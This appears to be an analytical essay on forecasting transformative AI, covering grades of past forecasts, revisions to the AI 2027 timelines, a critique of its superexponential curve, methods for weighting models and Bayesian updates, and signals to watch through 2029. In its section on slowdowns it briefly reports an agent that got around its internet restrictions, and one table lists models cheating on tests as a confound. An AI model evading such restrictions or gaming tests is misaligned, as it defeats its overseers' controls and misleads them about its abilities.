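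The researchers' median was 28 years too late, but it still allowed some chance of an early solution. If they thought a solution equally likely in each year that began without one, a median of 2054 implies a chance of nearly 5% by November 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% by 2040, which implies about 7% on the same assumption. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Nearly everyone made a serious error of judgement, but events with a 5% or 7% chance do happen, and measuring the miss in years makes the error look worse than these probabilities do.

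### Forecasts that held up or came too early

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. But this is only weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive late, because Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 quite possible, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

Company leaders provide the clearest examples of predictions that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a site that tracks public predictions, lists a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Even at Anthropic, Claude's share did not pass 90% until sometime between May and September 2026. The site also cites a report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below earlier projections. Investors who relied on those projections would have been too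 optimistic about OpenAI, while superforecasters were too pessimistic about the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Todd's finding suggests multiplying the waiting times that AI company leaders predict by between one and three. 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2025 Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two to three years, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five years. Applying the multiplier gives 2027 to 2034 for Amodei's forecast and 2028 to 2040 for Hassabis's. Nobody knows, though, whether leaders exaggerate as much when they forecast years ahead as when they forecast months ahead.

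Metaculus forecasters moved their dates later for a while. According to 80,000 Hours, their median for a general AI system went from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, though it was April 2030 at one point early that year. The median for a weakly general system moved ten months later between autumn 2025 and July 2026. Part of such a shift is automatic, because someone who sees the same chance of arrival every year has to move their median a year later for each year that passes without the milestone. The median for the weakly general system moved about as fast as the calendar, so its forecasters may have learned only that the system had not arrived yet. The median for the general system moved at least 28 months in about a year, which is more than this effect can explain.

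80,000 Hours explains why many people became more sceptical in 2025. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and developers could not afford to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. Training on mathematics and code also hadn't made models good at messier jobs, such as organising an event. The sceptics therefore expected slower progress in 2026, but the slowdown did not appear in tests, and both Metaculus medians have since moved earlier again. The sceptics' argument was reasonable, but it did not account for developers usually finding something new to scale up when an old method stops producing gains, a pattern 80,000 Hours itself mentioned.

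### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project grades its *AI 2027* scenario by comparing the pace of actual events with the pace in the scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Dividing the time to a milestone in the scenario by this percentage gives the time it would take at the actual pace. A milestone 21 months into the scenario would take 32 months at a 65% pace and 28 months at 75%. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%.

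The two grades cover different predictions, because the project dropped some older ones in August. Both also leave out much of the plot. Lifland and colleagues think the story was right about the automation of coding in early 2026, and roughly right that Chinese models would be six months behind (they estimate four). Contrary to the story, the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, and the leading companies are less secure against theft and sabotage. The largest numerical error was in the prediction of public attention to AI.

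A grade below 100% does not mean that the forecasters behind the scenario were too optimistic. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By the time they published it, according to 80,000 Hours, they expected a superhuman coder (a milestone close to the Automated Coder) about a year and a half later than in the scenario. Lifland's median for it was 2030. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2027, progress will have been slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected.

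The grade also depends on what the project measures. Naam's comparison with real research tasks at OpenAI would give a far lower grade. A steady 75% pace so far also doesn't show that reality will follow the later chapters, in which AI research speeds up sharply. The best evidence on that is METR's November estimate for Anthropic, which puts AI's contribution ahead of the scenario.

### How Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their minds

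In 2025 the project moved its forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. The table uses the milestones the two forecasters gave at the time, so only entries for the same milestone are comparable.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | TED-AI: 2032 |
| April 2025 | | TED-AI: 2031 |
| July 2025 | | TED-AI: 2033 |
| November 2025 | | TED-AI: 2035 |
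| January 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: early 2032; TED-AI: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030; TED-AI: about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | SAR: end of 2028 | slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | SAR: probably in 2027 | SAR: probably in 2027 |

The TED-AI forecasts that Lifland and colleagues gave in November put the group's medians for it around the end of 2027.

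Press reports exaggerated the first change of direction. In January 2026 HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, following The Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The later date is closer to Lifland's median than to Kokotajlo's. The earlier date came from the AI 2027 scenario, and neither of them had a median of 2027 when it was published. The project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and changed its public model to show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default.

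Some of the revisions were sensible responses to news. Lifland moved his forecast later in July 2025, partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Both men moved their forecasts earlier in April 2026, after new models kept to the faster trend in time horizons. Other revisions came from flaws in the method. According to 80,000 Hours, the original model did not properly allow for AI research getting harder over time. Fixing this moved the dates one to two years later without any news to justify the change, which showed that the earlier dates had been less reliable than they seemed.

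The strongest evidence that these forecasts are unstable comes from August to November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo found it striking that three ways of forecasting the Automated Coder gave almost the same answer, and the project became somewhat more confident. Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked like a more accurate date for a superhuman coder than December 2028, which his old model had given. Less than three months later, both expected a SAR, which is harder to build, in 2027. The three methods all extrapolated recent progress at the same few companies, so their agreement was a poor guide to how much the forecasts might change.

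There is a mathematical test for whether someone changes their mind too much. If a forecaster starts with probability p and handles evidence correctly, the squares of all their later changes should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

by the time the outcome is known. For someone who starts at 10%, that is 0.09. A single jump from 10% to 50% contributes 0.16. One such jump proves little, because real evidence sometimes arrives in large pieces, but a forecaster who made them regularly would be overreacting. Several small moves in the same direction suggest the opposite fault, since a forecaster who can predict their next revision should make it now. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November changes were of this kind, with people belatedly accepting what the companies had been telling them for months.

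Two forecasters and a handful of revisions are too few to show whether forecasters have been too slow or too fast. It would be too generous to treat every revision in the table as learning, and the table is more useful as a measure of error. Lifland's median for TED-AI has varied by roughly seven years in the 19 months since *AI 2027* came out. I would therefore treat any single date from the project as uncertain by several years, even when the reasons for the latest change are good.

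### From a missed benchmark to a date

Counting misses exaggerates the evidence that forecasters expect progress too late. If the four test results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to 1 in 500. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models could have caused all four. If the results always occurred together, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest of the four, which is 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The actual joint probability for each group is between these two figures, probably nearer the second. The results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon also share a cause, since developers were expanding reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

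The choice of tests adds to the problem, because panels are asked mostly about abilities that are about to improve. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark that no model will pass for 20 years, and developers work hard on the benchmarks that attract attention. A forecaster with an accurate view of AI as a whole could underestimate progress on most of these questions if they did not allow for how the questions are chosen.

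It is harder still to work out how many years a miss should shift an AGI forecast. From the end of 2025 to September 2026, the odds of solving a FrontierMath problem grew roughly four times as fast as Todd's two forecasts implied. Dividing the expert panel's 24-year wait for AGI by four moves its median from 2050 to 2032. The 80% time horizon passed the panel's expected level about eight months early, and subtracting eight months from the median gives 2049. The two results differ by 17 years, though both calculations use real misses from the same period.

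The right correction depends on how much of the remaining wait the tests measure. If a forecaster expects AI to need a years to master what tests cover and another b years for everything else, and progress on the tests turns out to be m times as fast as expected, then

corrected wait = a/m + b

If forecasters overestimate the time AI needs to pass the tests by a factor of four, one who allowed four years for the tests and 20 for everything else should cut the total from 24 years to 21. One who allowed 20 years for the tests and four for everything else should cut it to nine. Someone who thinks real work is mostly a harder version of the tests should therefore shorten their forecast much more than someone who thinks the tests leave out most of what matters.

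There is little direct evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. In the tournament, participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their views on long-run risks. Those risks included climate and weapons as well as AI, and the views were more about the probability of catastrophe than the date of AGI. The AI experts predicted AI test results more accurately than the superforecasters and also expected advanced AI sooner, in 2046 instead of 2060. This fits the idea that the superforecasters' long-range dates were too late, but it compares only two groups, and only nine AI experts gave a date. A better test will come in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave a 9% chance.

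Different parts of the consensus also need different corrections. Hadshar reports that Metaculus's median for a general AI system was 2040 in October 2022. By early 2025 it had moved to about 2030, roughly where it stands now. Metaculus forecasters seem to have made most of their correction already, so their past errors are a weak reason to change their current estimate. The case for correcting the expert panel is stronger, because its members were too slow on most of the recent questions and its median is still decades away. Moving that median a few years earlier seems reasonable even if tests cover only a small part of the work, but moving it to the mid-2030s requires believing that the tests cover most of the work.

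## How to build and defend an earlier distribution

A forecaster who thinks the consensus is too late has to publish probabilities of her own, and show which assumptions other people would have to share to accept them. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the milestone, with a test that an outsider could apply.
2. Find the consensus question closest to it and adjust for the differences.
3. Name the input behind the disagreement. This will usually be the growth rate, the capability level required, the feedback from AI research or the lag before deployment.
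4. Run at least two models that could fail for different reasons.
5. Combine them with the consensus, using stated weights.
6. Report how far the answer moves when each input or weight changes.

### The milestone and the inputs

A vague milestone makes a forecast almost impossible to refute. When Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define the milestone more precisely to make the forecast testable. The post also described the lack of intermediate predictions from Anthropic as unfortunate, since they would have shown early on whether the forecast was on course.

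As a worked example, suppose the milestone is AGI as the expert panel defined it, but without the vote, and the forecaster wants the probability that it arrives by the end of 2029. All the probabilities and weights below are illustrative.

Our forecaster puts the consensus probability of transformative AI by the end of 2029 at 15%, which already takes some judgement. Spreading the panel's 40% by 2050 evenly over the years from 2027 gives 5%, but the panel answered before most of the evidence from 2026 was available. Interpolating between Metaculus's quartiles gives about 42%, but Metaculus's question is about a system that only has to pass a set of tests and build a model car.

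Next she builds a trend model. It starts from Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon of four hours in April 2026, doubles it every four months until it reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours, and adds eight months for the system to go on sale and handle ordinary jobs. The median is December 2029, so the model gives a probability of about 50% by the end of that year. In the table, she changes one input at a time.

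| Input | Original value | New value | New median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | doubles every 4 months | every 5 months | September 2030 | 9 months later |
| Capability required | 1 work-year | 3 work-years | June 2030 | 6 months later |
| Feedback | every doubling takes equally long | each takes 10% less time than the last | December 2028 | 11 months earlier |
| Deployment lag | 8 months | 24 months | April 2031 | 16 months later |

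Someone who rejects her date can now point to the row they dispute. If they think AI will need two years to go from passing tests to doing ordinary jobs, arguing with them about computing power would waste time. The size of each change depends on how far she moved the input, so she should test values that well-informed people defend.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows why stating a forecast's inputs also helps when one of them proves wrong. Its author had expected the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was around 20 times as long, and he thinks well over 100 times is plausible. The difference between four and 20 is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at four months per doubling. Because he had stated the ratio, he could correct it and keep the rest of his forecast.

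A different kind of model would be less likely to fail when this one does. One option is the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, though it also needs a sensitivity test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that real progress ran at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace using their preferred ways of averaging, but the median over individual predictions was 84%. The scenario's takeoff would begin in December 2027 at a 65% pace and in May 2027 at an 84% pace.

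### Combining the models with the consensus

Suppose the forecaster's other model, in which AI speeds up AI research, gives 70% by the end of 2029. She gives the consensus a weight of 0.5, the trend model 0.3 and the feedback model 0.2. The weighted average is

0.5 × 15% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 36.5%

She could instead average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 33%. The weighted average makes sense if each weight is her probability that the source is the right one to trust. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to nearly certain sources. If the feedback model gave 99% instead of 70%, the weighted average would rise only to 42%, but the log-odds average would rise to 51%. A forecaster with an overconfident model should therefore prefer the weighted average.

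| Weights on consensus, trend and feedback | Weighted average | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.12, 0.08 | 24% | 21% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 36.5% | 33% |
| 0.2, 0.48, 0.32 | 49% | 48% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 32.5% | 30% |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 42.5% | 39% |

The conclusion depends most on the weight the forecaster gives the consensus. Reducing that weight from 0.8 to 0.2, while keeping the models' relative weights the same, raises the weighted average by 26 percentage points. Moving all the models' weight from the trend to the feedback model raises it by only ten points, and the choice of averaging method matters even less. She would have to give the consensus a weight below 0.19 to call the milestone more likely than not by the end of 2029.

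The choice of consensus question matters almost as much. The weighted average is 31.5% with the panel's 5% and 50% with Metaculus's 42%, so two people using the same models and weights could differ by 18.5 points because they looked up different forecasts.

She should also give readers a reason for each weight. She could defend giving the panels 0.5, rather than deferring to them fully, by pointing to their slow forecasts over the 18 months that Todd scored. The trend model gets only 0.3 because Naam finds much slower growth on real research tasks than on tests. The feedback model gets the least because its main support is a report whose best evidence the public can't see. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

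Testing inputs one at a time can make a forecast look more robust than it is, because the two models share data. If time horizons double every seven months, the trend model might fall to 20% and the feedback model to 40%. The combined forecast would drop from 36.5% to 21.5%, whereas lowering the trend model alone would leave it at 27.5%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent critics challenge the core assumptions of influential models as well as check their sensitivity. A volunteer wrote the critique that did the most to test a short-timeline model in this way.

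### When the curve decides the answer

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code behind *AI 2027*'s timeline model. The model forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its staff. One version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

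4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one work-year. The formula gives an arrival time of 33.5 months if the starting horizon is 15 minutes, and 44.7 months if it is 15 nanoseconds. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays arrival by only 11 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be more than 13 years. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

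The modellers gave this curve about 40% of their probability and treated the 10% reduction as exactly known. They argued that the trend had recently sped up, and that an AI able to do month-long tasks needs few new skills to do two-month tasks. Titotal replied that these arguments support some kind of acceleration, but not this curve in particular. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, which had too few points (11) to show which was right. Both matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

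Titotal found a different problem in the modellers' preferred version, which was supposed to start from the date when AI would reach the top score on a set of research-engineering tests. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices. Titotal had also said the write-up's tables omitted this input, but he withdrew that criticism after finding the input in one of them.

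Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to remove one argument for the accelerating curve, and he ran his own simulations and found that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. His revised version allowed for uncertainty in the 10% and moved his dates later by about two years. Titotal still saw little justification for the curve and thought the added complexity made the model harder to check.

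The project replaced the model in December 2025, but the forecast still depended on the shape of the curve. When one forum user set the new model so that time horizons grew at a steady rate with effective compute, the Automated Coder did not arrive until 2042. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about this curve as a huge weakness of forecasts from time horizons, because it can lead to vastly different dates.

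They therefore added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simple form, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The wait is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

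This gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the least certain requirement no longer has the largest effect on the date. But if uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date moves almost two years later. The new method still assumes a curve, but most of the disagreement is now about how much AI helps programmers today, which researchers can measure.

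The critique showed that the model gave little support for an early date, but not that the date was wrong. The same forecasters now expect automated AI research in 2027, mostly because of METR's report. Even if they turn out to be right, little of their success will be due to the 2025 curve.

### Allowing for what the model leaves out

Lifland adjusts his models' dates, sometimes later and sometimes earlier, to account for possible errors and omissions. In 2025 he expected a superhuman coder later than his model did, partly because he suspected it contained errors he had not yet found. In January 2026 he placed the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his new model did. He placed TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because it ignored the chance that AI would also speed up chip design and the wider economy.

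His August adjustment was smaller, since the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. His co-author Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% by January 2035 to 80%. One way to produce such numbers is to give the model some chance of being useless:

P = (1 − e) × P(model) + e × P(fallback)

The formula gives Halstead's figures if e is 20% and the fallback forecast is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. He may have reached them differently, but a forecaster who writes the allowance this way has to state how often she expects such a model to fail and what she would believe without it.

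The allowance for model error shouldn't always push dates later. If Lifland and colleagues' November reading of METR's report was correct, their August model was too slow, and caution about model error had moved some of their forecasts in the wrong direction. A modeller can also apply the allowance twice. In the worked example, the 0.5 weight on the consensus already protects against both models failing, so heavily discounting each model first would double-count that risk.

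Dates taken from detailed scenarios need a separate correction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year. A commenter in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* points out that a writer who always chooses the most likely next step will arrive at a date earlier than even the most likely one, because delays can be much longer than time savings. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of six and a 20% chance of 12. Choosing the most likely time for each step gives a total of 15 months. But the steps take 28.5 months on average, and if they are independent, the chance of finishing in 15 months is about 3%.

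### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's two most recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues made this explicit only in August. Their earlier documentation implied that they had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they had given the question little thought, and some of them had assumed there would be none. Metaculus's forecasts are about what will actually happen, so someone comparing them with the AI Futures Project's could have mistaken a difference in assumptions for a disagreement about AI.

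OpenAI's training pauses show that the difference now arises in practice. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it would pause all other training and tool use involving its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

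Pauses of a few weeks hardly change a forecast for 2029. In the worked example, the probability of arrival grows by about one percentage point a month, so a two-week pause lowers the forecast by about half a point and a year-long halt lowers it by about 12. A long halt would probably need agreement between companies or new laws. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December, Anthropic's chief executive had published a second essay on pacing AI development, with five elements for legislation. OpenAI had proposed tracking how well its base models predict text, which could help companies control the pace.

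To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, the forecaster needs the probability of a slowdown and its effect. Suppose she gives 30% to a serious slowdown that would halve the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029. She should then multiply a conditional forecast by

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

The 36.5% in the worked example mixed conditional and unconditional forecasts, because the models' figures were conditional on no slowdown and the consensus figure was not. Multiplying the models' figures by 0.85 before averaging gives an unconditional 32%. Dividing the consensus figure by 0.85 instead gives 38%, conditional on no slowdown. People need the conditional figure to decide whether to support a pause and the unconditional one to plan a career, so a forecaster should publish both.

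The slowdown estimate is probably the weakest number in the calculation. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) compares Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* with what happened. The technical predictions were mostly right, including the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the political and cultural ones were wrong. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, so a good record of predicting capabilities is becoming a weaker reason to trust someone's overall forecast.

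### How wide the distribution should be

Toby Ord argued in 2026 that most people should hold "broad timelines", neither short nor long. Experts disagree so much that a narrow forecast implies nearly all other well-informed forecasts are wrong. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world and double the pace of scientific progress was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

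He also observed that forecasters with early medians often have broad distributions. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028 and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. He put a 28% chance on TED-AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% on the next term, 13% on the one after and 24% on later. A government that planned only for his median would be unprepared for most of these outcomes.

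Several people discussing Ord's argument agreed about the uncertainty but disagreed about how to respond to it. One commenter, who gave 25% to fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. They argued that fewer people have prepared for it, it is more dangerous, and work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI takes longer. This is a good argument about where to put effort, but not a reason to raise the probability of an early date. Another commenter's friends considered "between 2030 and 2040" too vague to be useful. Someone suggested giving the dates by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, which seems a sensible compromise.

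Evidence should sometimes narrow a forecast. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty on average, particularly if timelines looked shorter. If they looked longer, the uncertainty could grow, because probability would spread over more distant years. METR's report appeared after Ord's essay, so a forecaster who trusts the report could reasonably hold a narrower distribution than Ord recommended.

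Making the distribution too wide also reduces its accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives 35% to arrival in 2027 and another gives 5%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the 35% forecast does better on average if the true chance is above 16%, even though 5% looks more cautious.

Forecasters' views are less settled than their published curves suggest. In the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, one participant described his position relative to theirs, then looked at his numbers again and withdrew the description, saying that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". An interval of a year or two is hard to justify when a forecaster's median can move by that much after an afternoon's thought.

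Ord is right about the later part of the distribution, where there is little evidence. A forecaster can put more probability on the next few years and still keep a long tail. In the worked example, a 32% chance by the end of 2029 is about 12% a year. If the yearly chance then halves to 6% because growth in computing power slows, the median is the end of 2034 and the cumulative chance reaches 90% in 2060. A plan based on this forecast has to work whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or in the 2040s. Mowshowitz, whose median is much earlier, likewise rejects plans that fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and plans that fail if it doesn't.

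### A sample statement

A forecaster who accepted the illustrative numbers could publish this:

> I think the expert panel's date for AGI is too late. I give a 32% chance that, by the end of 2029, a company will sell an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation, at no more than five times their cost. My median is the end of 2034, and I give a 25% chance that it happens after 2045 or never. These figures include a 30% chance of a serious deliberate slowdown; if nobody slows AI down, I would give 38% by the end of 2029. I put half my weight on the consensus, 30% on a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and 20% on a model in which AI speeds up AI research. I expect task length to keep doubling every four months, and AI to manage ordinary jobs about eight months after it can do year-long tasks in tests. If that lag is two years, my trend model's median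 moves from December 2029 to April 2031. If I put 80% of my weight on the consensus, my 2029 figure would fall from 32% to 22%; if I put 20% on it, the figure would rise to 42%.

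## Observations that would support or weaken an earlier forecast

New evidence favours an early forecast of transformative AI only to the extent that it was more probable under that forecast than under a later one. A forecaster who has published an early date will see new evidence almost every week, and most of it will seem to support her. But a record test score that fits a forecast of 2028 usually fits a forecast of 2050 as well.

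### How far one result should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one view than under another. Bayes' rule applies it to the odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecaster gives a short timeline a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 0.25. She then sees a result that had a 60% chance of occurring on the short timeline and a 20% chance on the longer one. Because the result was three times as likely on the short timeline, her odds triple to 0.75 and her probability rises to 43%. If the result had not appeared, her odds would have halved, because its absence was half as likely on the short timeline (40% against 80%), and her probability would have fallen to 11%. She has reason to raise her probability after seeing the result only if she would have lowered it had the result not appeared.

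Another result then arrives, also with a 60% chance on the short timeline and a 20% chance on the longer one. If the two results are independent, she multiplies her odds by 3 again and reaches 69%. But both may come from the same unusually large training run. In that case, the first result makes the second more likely on either timeline, with a chance of perhaps 75% on the short one and 50% on the longer one. The ratio is then only 1.5, so her probability should be 53%.

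Computing power, benchmark scores and revenue are linked because investment pays for chips, chips make better models possible, better models earn money, and that money attracts more investment. Three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a forecaster's probability of early transformative AI from 20% to 87%. If the ratios are 3, 1.5 and 1.2 once she accounts for the signals she has already counted, they raise it to 57%.

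Measures of capability can also share a cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits different curves to four such measures and compares how well they predict data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models drove it, so the three results are not independent evidence for an earlier forecast.

One way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to predict each signal from the others before looking at it. The leading developers' revenue has slightly more than tripled each year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year. If both do the same next year, revenue adds almost no evidence beyond the scores. If revenue rises fivefold while the best score again rises 15 points, customers have probably found uses that the tests miss, and the forecaster can count some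 of the extra growth as separate evidence.

The same result can also move two people's forecasts in opposite directions. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months throughout 2027, someone who expected automated research to cut the doubling time to two months should move her dates later, while someone who expected it to return to seven months should move his earlier.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2029

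The table compares two views. On the short view, a company probably has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, and AGI follows by about 2029. On the longer view, AGI arrives around 2050, the expert panel's median forecast. The percentages are illustrative, and forecasters should replace them with their own estimates before the results come in.

| Observation | By | Chance on the short view | Chance on the longer view | Ratio | What could mislead |
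|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds 80% success on eight-hour test tasks | mid-2027 | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | models that cheat; estimated human times |
| Outsiders with internal data find a second company progressing at least 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025 | end of 2027 | 70% | 25% | 2.8 | catching up with rivals; one very large training run |
| Independent reviewers of Anthropic's unredacted data find that AI alone speeds up progress at least 1.5 times | end of 2027, if they get the data | 80% | 35% | 2.3 | an unusually slow baseline |
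| The 80% horizon on a fixed set of real research requests reaches two hours | end of 2027 | 60% | 10% | 6 | training on those requests; lenient marking |
| METR's doubling time over the year is six months or longer | end of 2027 | 15% | 50% | 0.3 | a change of test tasks |
| A company has a SAR | end of 2027 | 60% | 2% | 30 | secrecy; a claim without a trial |
| OpenAI announces an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 75% | 45% | 1.7 | OpenAI sets the definition and judges the result |
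| Independent experts accept most AI answers to 20 unpublished research questions | end of 2028 | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | questions that suit AI; picking the best of many attempts |
| AI completes 80% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index | mid-2029 | 85% | 20% | 4.3 | training on similar jobs |

The ratios cannot simply be multiplied, because faster research at one or two companies could cause most of the results in the table.

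In the eight-hour row, success by mid-2027 would barely raise a 20% belief in the short view, but failure would have a ratio of 0.25 and cut it to 6%. Most of the expert panel had expected an 80% horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, which implies eight hours in about October 2027 if the horizon doubles every seven months. But Mythos Preview had already reached four hours in April 2026, so people on both sides should now expect eight hours well before October 2027.

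OpenAI is the obvious second company to check for acceleration. Its internal index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year, only 1.17 times the 14 points on Epoch AI's index, and the two indexes use different tests. An acceleration of 1.5 times from Epoch AI's 14 points would mean about 21 points a year. An outside reviewer would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of larger budgets. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If METR did the second review with the same methods, any error in those methods would affect both results, so a different group would provide better evidence.

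Part of the check at Anthropic may need no new access. If Anthropic releases the three internal models that METR included in its estimate, Epoch AI can score them on its index and see whether they lie on the steeper line. The redacted evidence is harder to get, and Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data on real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's. The best evidence for acceleration therefore comes from Anthropic, while the best evidence of poor reliability comes from OpenAI. If Anthropic's agents were as unreliable as OpenAI's while its research ran twice as fast, low reliability would be a much weaker objection to short timelines. OpenAI wants the law to require such disclosures by making laboratories "track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement".

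The horizon on real research requests is probably the most useful row, because it has a high ratio and an early date, and OpenAI already collects much of the data. The 80% horizon on these requests was about 16 minutes in October 2026. By the end of 2027, it will be a little over three hours if it doubles every four months, and under 40 minutes if it doubles once a year. A threshold of two hours separates the two views well.

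OpenAI's target for March 2028 is less useful because of how the company judged an earlier one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it had met its goal of creating an automated research intern by September 2026. That goal included well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher several days. A month later, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents still failed about two thirds of tasks lasting four to eight hours. An announcement in 2028 could likewise describe a system that needs a lot of help.

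A SAR would be much stronger evidence, but only if the company proved that it had one. It could prove this by giving AI a research programme for three months and comparing the results with those of excellent researchers without AI. There may be earlier signs. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings, and Help Net Security reports that high-level planning was still rare in August. If agents began to choose a large share of the directions, and researchers kept those choices after review, a SAR would be much closer.

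Experts evaluating AI-led research should see every answer, including the failures, and judge them without knowing whether people or AI produced them. An AI that produces one publishable paper in 50 attempts can still be useful to a company, but the company still needs people who can identify that paper.

### Evidence that deserves little weight

Scores on a nearly solved benchmark are the weakest evidence in common use. FrontierMath Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so a rise from 95% to 98% means a model solved one more problem. Forecasters on both sides expect scores near the top of such a test to rise slowly. Even a score above human level may mean little. Second Thoughts points out that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 and were still useless for most tasks.

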